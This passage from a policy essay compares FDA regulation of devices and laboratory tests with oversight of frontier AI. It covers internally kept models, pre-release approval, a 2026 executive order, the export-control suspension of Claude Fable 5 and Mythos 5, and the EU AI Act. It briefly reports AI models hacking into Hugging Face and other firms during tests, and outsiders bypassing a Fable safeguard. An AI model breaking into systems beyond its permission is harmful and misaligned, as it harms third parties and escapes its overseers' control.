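That growth made the tests harder to regulate. There were so many that the cost of compliance ran to billions of dollars. To make the rule easier to comply with, the FDA exempted most existing tests from premarket review, including many of the kind it had cited as dangerous. When the rule was challenged in court, the judge treated the FDA's long tolerance of the tests as a reason to doubt that it had ever had the authority to regulate them.

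Leaving laboratories alone also did a lot of good. They developed tests that became standard care, including those for inherited breast cancer risk. If the FDA had demanded full premarket review in 1976, some of those tests might have come years later. But the agency could have started with a register and injury reports, the first things it asked for in 2024. These would have cost laboratories far less than review and given the FDA real data in place of 20 case studies. A laboratory might have sued and won, but Congress would then have faced the question of FDA authority while the industry was still small.

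General-purpose chatbots are now in a similar position. The FDA has so far let disclaimers keep them outside its rules, and its August 2026 paper left open how far its authority extends. The longer the agency goes without answering, the more reason developers have to assume that its authority doesn't cover chatbots, and the more history a future judge can cite against it.

### Is a hosted model a service?

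Customers of a hosted AI model, like customers of a blood-testing laboratory, send something in and get an answer back, while the seller keeps the machinery. A developer could therefore argue, as the laboratories did, that it sells a service, not a product. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025), in *District Court Strikes Down FDA’s LDT Rule*, expect the judgment to encourage challenges to the FDA's regulation of other services.

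Jordan's emphasis on physical objects probably doesn't give AI developers a further argument that their models, being software, aren't devices. In 2016 Congress removed certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which it would not have needed to do if software could never be one. The FDA also disagreed that devices must be tangible, but told the court that the court didn't need to decide, because laboratory equipment is tangible.

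The comparison also has a more important flaw. Jordan was describing trained people who perform a test for a particular doctor's patient. The radiologist in his example makes a judgment and can lose a licence for a reckless one. When a chatbot tells someone at home that their chest pain is probably indigestion, no professional performs a test or makes a judgment. A hosted model is therefore closer to the X-ray machine, or to a machine that reads its own X-rays.

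The judge's argument from CLIA doesn't apply to AI either. He inferred from that law that Congress wanted CMS to oversee laboratory services, but no equivalent federal law sets standards for AI services. If a court held that hosted models were services outside device law, no other regulator would be in place to oversee them.

The FDA's point about business models, however, is even more persuasive for AI than for blood tests. A developer can offer the same weights as a download or through its own website, and can switch between the two in an afternoon. If only the download counted as a product, the law would give developers a reason to host their models. Hosting is safer in some respects, but the definition would favor it only by accident. Legislators writing new laws can avoid this problem. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, for example, state that a developer may place a general-purpose model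 on the market through an online interface as well as by download.

### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only when a company sells a product has a bigger gap, because it doesn't cover models kept for internal use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they offer the public, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A regulator who certifies models before release would never see the ones that stay internal.

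A model used only by the people who built it resembles a test that never leaves its laboratory, and some of the reasons for tolerating those tests seem to apply. The builders know the model's weaknesses better than any customer would, and they can switch it off.

The result of a laboratory-developed test goes to a patient, and someone usually pays for it, which gave the FDA a basis for arguing that the test was commercially distributed. A model that only employees use may have no customers, so a regulator whose authority depends on sales would have an even weaker claim over it than the FDA had over laboratories.

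The risk does not shrink in the same way. A bad blood test harms only the patients who take it, one at a time. An internal model could write faulty code for products that millions of people use, or help train the next model and pass on its flaws. Someone could steal it. It could also act directly on the outside world without working for any customer, as Claude Mythos 5 did during a government safety test. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

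Existing AI laws deal with this only partly. The recitals to the EU AI Act say that its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's SB 53 goes further. It requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to get permission for that use.

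CLIA offers a better model than device law here, because a laboratory needs a CLIA certificate before it accepts a specimen, whether or not it charges anyone. An AI law could apply once a developer trains a model above a certain size, or first gives it access to the company's systems. Inspectors could then ask about a model that no customer will use, but they would have to know that it exists. Patients and doctors can complain about a laboratory's bad result, whereas the developer's employees may be the only people who see an internal model's mistakes.

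## Reviewing frontier models before release: the "FDA for AI" dispute

Device and laboratory law mostly applies to products sold for a stated purpose and to tests run on patients, so it misses much of what a frontier model can do. Some people therefore want a new law requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing such a model, a proposal often called an "FDA for AI". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, sees the results, and uses them to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as release. Firms test carefully because they need permission, and the results give the regulator grounds for its decision.

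The United States has no such system for AI. But in June 2026 it forced two frontier models off the market, ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out licensing them.

### The case for approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to require approval of the model itself because its risks can spread to every product built on it. The institute's 2023 proposal would also make developers notify a regulator before large training runs and pay for outside audits. Developers would have to show that their models were safe enough, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that they were dangerous. The institute thought this would take a well-funded agency and cited, for scale, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

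*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the US research group AI Now Institute, makes a different argument, that requiring evidence before sale produces knowledge. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how drugs worked, and companies had little reason to find out. Once companies needed evidence to enter the market, they paid for the research. AI companies might similarly learn more about their models if they couldn't sell them without evidence. The paper also argues that a regulator is most powerful before a sale, because a large technology company can treat later fines as a cost of doing business.

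Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies need approval repeatedly. They earn more from new drugs than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. Frontier developers would probably have the same incentive, since they release new models even more often.

The two institutes disagree about where to require approval before release. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods best fit finished applications, because testers can check whether an application does its job. For foundation models, it considers identifying all the possible harms beforehand a "potentially intractable" problem, and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency.

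Part of the disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. If the concern is a hospital tool misreading a scan, the tool is best tested for its use in hospitals. But a model can help someone break into a power company's computers without anyone building an application on it, so a review that covered only applications would miss that harm.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

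Carpenter and Ezell are more sceptical of approval than the Ada Lovelace Institute, but they don't call it impossible. Their objections are most persuasive when compared with how the FDA handles a drug.

A drug is a particular molecule, so if some of the thousands of patients taking it develop liver damage, their reports are all evidence about the same product. An AI model is less fixed. Customers can retrain it, connect it to new tools or write new instructions for it, and each change may alter the risk, so a report about one version may be weak evidence about another. Device makers compare each new version with the last one cleared. That could work for a hosted model but not for downloadable weights, which anyone can change without telling anyone else.

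Uncertainty about the harms is a more basic problem. FDA reviewers know that drugs often injure the liver, how to measure the injury and what it does to patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to many AI risks, and that some may not have occurred to anyone. A panel of AI testers could make the same kind of mistake as financial regulators, who ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

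This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to a narrower finding, for example that skilled testers couldn't get the model to help with a listed set of cyberattacks. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against overreacting to uncertainty. Someone can always imagine a model ending the world, so a regulator that refused models on that basis would never approve any.

AI risks can also spread to people who never used the product. A faulty hip implant harms the patients who have one, whereas a model released in one country could help someone attack a hospital in another. Approval in one country would therefore protect people less than drug approval does, unless other countries had similar rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. European regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA, but over decades they moved towards the American approach,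 and the FDA did not relax its standards to compete.

Finally, many organisations share the work of making and using a model, and there may be none that knows enough to test it fully. Medicine has this problem too, but doctors, insurers and courts help control how people use an approved drug, and AI has few equivalents. Carpenter and Ezell think a regulator could at least detect the training of large models, because it requires huge data centres. This method would become less useful if training got cheaper.

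Review before release may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal a model's weights before any regulator has seen the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before training some models.

Events in 2026 added another reason to examine what happens before release. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar intrusions by its own models. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, these break-ins happened during tests. Drug trials can also harm people, but their volunteers have agreed to take part, unlike the targets of these break-ins. A law requiring more testing would have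 to include rules for containing the tests.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA grew in stages. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement that makers prove their drugs were effective followed in 1962. A gradual approach to AI could start with registration and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators would then learn partly from disasters, and that the worst disasters might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

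### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that he confirmed the White House was studying an order that would let the administration block models it considered unsafe. OpenAI was reportedly in favour, while Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations.

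President Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order in May, a few hours beforehand, over concerns about competition with China. He signed a version of the order on 2 June. Just Security reports that the final version cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft already contained that clause. If so, the administration had dropped Hassett's idea before it cancelled the ceremony.

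Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells officials to create a classified set of tests for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

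Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order's wording. The FDA took far longer to review PathAI's image viewer, but it had to decide whether the viewer was good enough. Under the order, the NSA does not have to pass or fail a model.

The order is also narrow, since its benchmark covers cyberattacks but not pathogens or bad medical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money for the work.

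There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, since the government could publish it without revealing the questions. Without a public threshold, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and nobody else can check that the NSA treats similar models alike.

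### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't reveal the contents. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group of companies, and Forlini found it unclear afterward whether it was final.

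Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to the sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models with "state of the art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who used it. Several officials would take part, with no single office in charge.

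The framework leaves out models with downloadable weights. This is understandable in a voluntary scheme aimed at the most capable systems, which have mostly been closed. But early review is most valuable for the excluded models, because a developer can't withdraw them after release as it can a closed model.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" on X. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The large companies that attended could start preparing for a review while smaller rivals did not know what it would involve. The White House had still not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September.

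### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Outsiders then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the licence requirement as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

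Customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic's other models still worked, but Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that customers might have to repeat their validation before switching to them. A hospital in that position would have been like a laboratory that was offered a different model of scanner after its own stopped working one evening.

On 26 June the department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company added a new safeguard, which also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the other conditions: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard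 Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How the suspension compares with a device recall

To force a device recall, the FDA first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to warn its users. It can then expand the order to require a recall. The table compares this procedure with what happened in June.

| | FDA-ordered device recall | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
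|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law written for dangerous devices | Export control law, used in a new way |
| Published standard | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | None for judging a model's safeguards |
| Evidence | The FDA states its grounds in the order | Anthropic says it got no specific details in the letter and only verbal evidence |
| Notice | The company can consult the FDA first | The order took effect immediately |
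| Appeal | A hearing within ten days, then the courts | Private talks, and a customer's lawsuit that ended without a ruling |

The legal basis was doubtful. Export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, even inside the US, and treats it as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and gets an answer hasn't received the technology, because they never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. But the department's rules don't count potential access alone as a release.

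Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 stating that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented but accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

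A standard for judging safeguards was also missing. When the FDA considers a recall, it can ask how likely the device is to injure someone and how badly. Anthropic says the AI industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a failed safeguard is. It has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would cover how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack become possible, how much work they take, and how easily others could find the same method. These criteria are sensible, but the companies that wrote them also make the products regulators would use them to judge.

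The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The company also reports that researchers at Commerce's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate.

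On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the missing information. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks which technical evaluations the department relied on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, when it first told Anthropic of its concerns, and who could decide to restore access. A company that receives an FDA recall order would already know most of this.

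The need to act quickly can't explain why the government had no public standard, or why it gave the company no formal hearing once the danger had passed. Urgency is still the department's strongest defence, because a month of hearings before any action would be absurd if a model really can help people attack hospitals or banks. But the FDA can act quickly too, since the company gets its hearing after the order to stop distribution.

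Just Security notes that Commerce has fairly often used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of computer chips to China. Those letters do less damage because each affects one seller and some foreign buyers. The June letter cut off users around the world, including Americans it didn't cover.

Challenging the department in court would have been difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued anyway on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the department could do the same thing again.

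### Three readings of the same events

Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the US now has something worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that a formal regulator would at least have to explain its decisions, stay within powers set by Congress and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

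OpenAI's experience supports him. In late June it gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and delayed the public launch until 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". In 高's report, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says that a company can't really refuse a voluntary review once the White House sees a national security risk.

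Londoño goes further than his evidence when he concludes that companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to testing. By its own account, Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation didn't protect the company in June. That may be worse for the voluntary scheme, because developers have less reason to join if the government can still withdraw a model three days after release.

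The Just Security article takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the order's cyber benchmark a good foundation and argues that the government should make review mandatory. Testers can measure cyber skill more objectively than most other dangers because they can check whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it. A voluntary scheme also can't bind a reckless developer, or one that changes its mind. The author works for the director of a New York University centre, who had already proposed mandatory review.

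The point about measurement is sound, but better measurement would not have settled the dispute in June. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so nobody needed a benchmark to show that Fable's underlying model was highly capable. The dispute was over whether Fable's safeguards were good enough to release that capability to the public. Officials can use a capability benchmark to choose which models to review, but to decide whether to approve one, they would also need a standard for its safeguards.

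The administration officially opposes licensing and denies that it has a licensing system. In the order's opening section, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". There is a serious argument against licensing. An approval process would slow developers down, and officials might delay a model that could help hospitals and banks repair their software before attackers found the flaws. But the administration weakened its case by using export controls ten days after the order. Developers now face some of the risks of licensing without knowing what they would have to do to pass.

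### What reviewers are allowed to see

A drug company seeking FDA approval must submit extensive evidence, and the agency monitors the trials as they happen. Reviewers of frontier models usually depend on what the developer chooses to share.

The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would get access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

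When the controls ended in June, Anthropic promised the government more cooperation. Officials would get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the testers. That would help officials judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which was the question at issue in June. But it is one company's promise, whereas the FDA can legally demand data such as clinical trial results. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that developers may not have documented their internal tests in detail, so even a cooperative developer might have gaps in its records.

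A government reviewer would also need enough staff to use its access. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. Reviewing a few frontier developers would take far fewer examiners. But a team given a new model for 30 days without the developer's records of earlier tests would probably spend much of its time finding out what the developer already knew.

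Outside audits may become more common. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 December, the Russian state news outlet Sputnik quoted the White House as saying that the companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026).

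An auditor hired by the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to published accounting standards and can lose their licence for approving false accounts. The AI companies would write their own minimum standards, and breaking a "morally binding" promise carries no legal penalty.

### What Congress and the companies want

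Several proposals in Congress would replace these arrangements with a law. The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill. The Congressional Research Service also lists a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. A law could require a developer to test its model and publish the results without giving anyone the power to block its release.

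The companies disagree about how far a law should go. 高 describes their positions in August.

| Company | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One national security standard that replaces state AI laws |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing, independent assessment, and government power to block dangerous models |
| Google | An industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits |
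| Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | No early restrictions on models, especially ones with open weights |

OpenAI planned to get a mandatory standard by starting with the states. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, so that Congress could then adopt rules that were already common. Anthropic opposed cancelling the state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. It still supported a power to block models after the June suspension, and said in a statement that day that such a power should be part of a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

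Each company's position suits its business to some extent. Developers of closed models can afford a large compliance department and may gain if smaller rivals can't. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it benefits when more organisations train and run models. These interests don't make any of the companies wrong, but they are a reason for Congress to ask independent researchers what a review would cost a small developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute also saw the cost to smaller companies as a weakness of the FDA's approach.

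### The EU's duties without certification

The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, regulates general-purpose models without approving each one individually. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model.

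None of this leads to a certificate. The Act does require a formal assessment before sale for some high-risk uses of AI, much as EU device law does for scanners. But the developer of the underlying general-purpose model assesses the model's risks itself, and the Commission can check afterwards. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

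The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It must act under a published law, and the developer can respond to its findings and challenge its decision in the EU's courts. This is close to the process that Anthropic and Cato, for different reasons, said was missing in June. The EU process would probably be slower in an emergency, and the Commission would still need a way to decide how serious a failed safeguard was.

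The EU approach regulates the developer's conduct, so it doesn't have to define what a general-purpose model is for. It is more demanding for developers than the American framework because they can't opt out. But it gives the public less assurance than an FDA clearance gives a hospital buying a scanner, because a developer can lawfully release a frontier model in Europe before any official has tested it.
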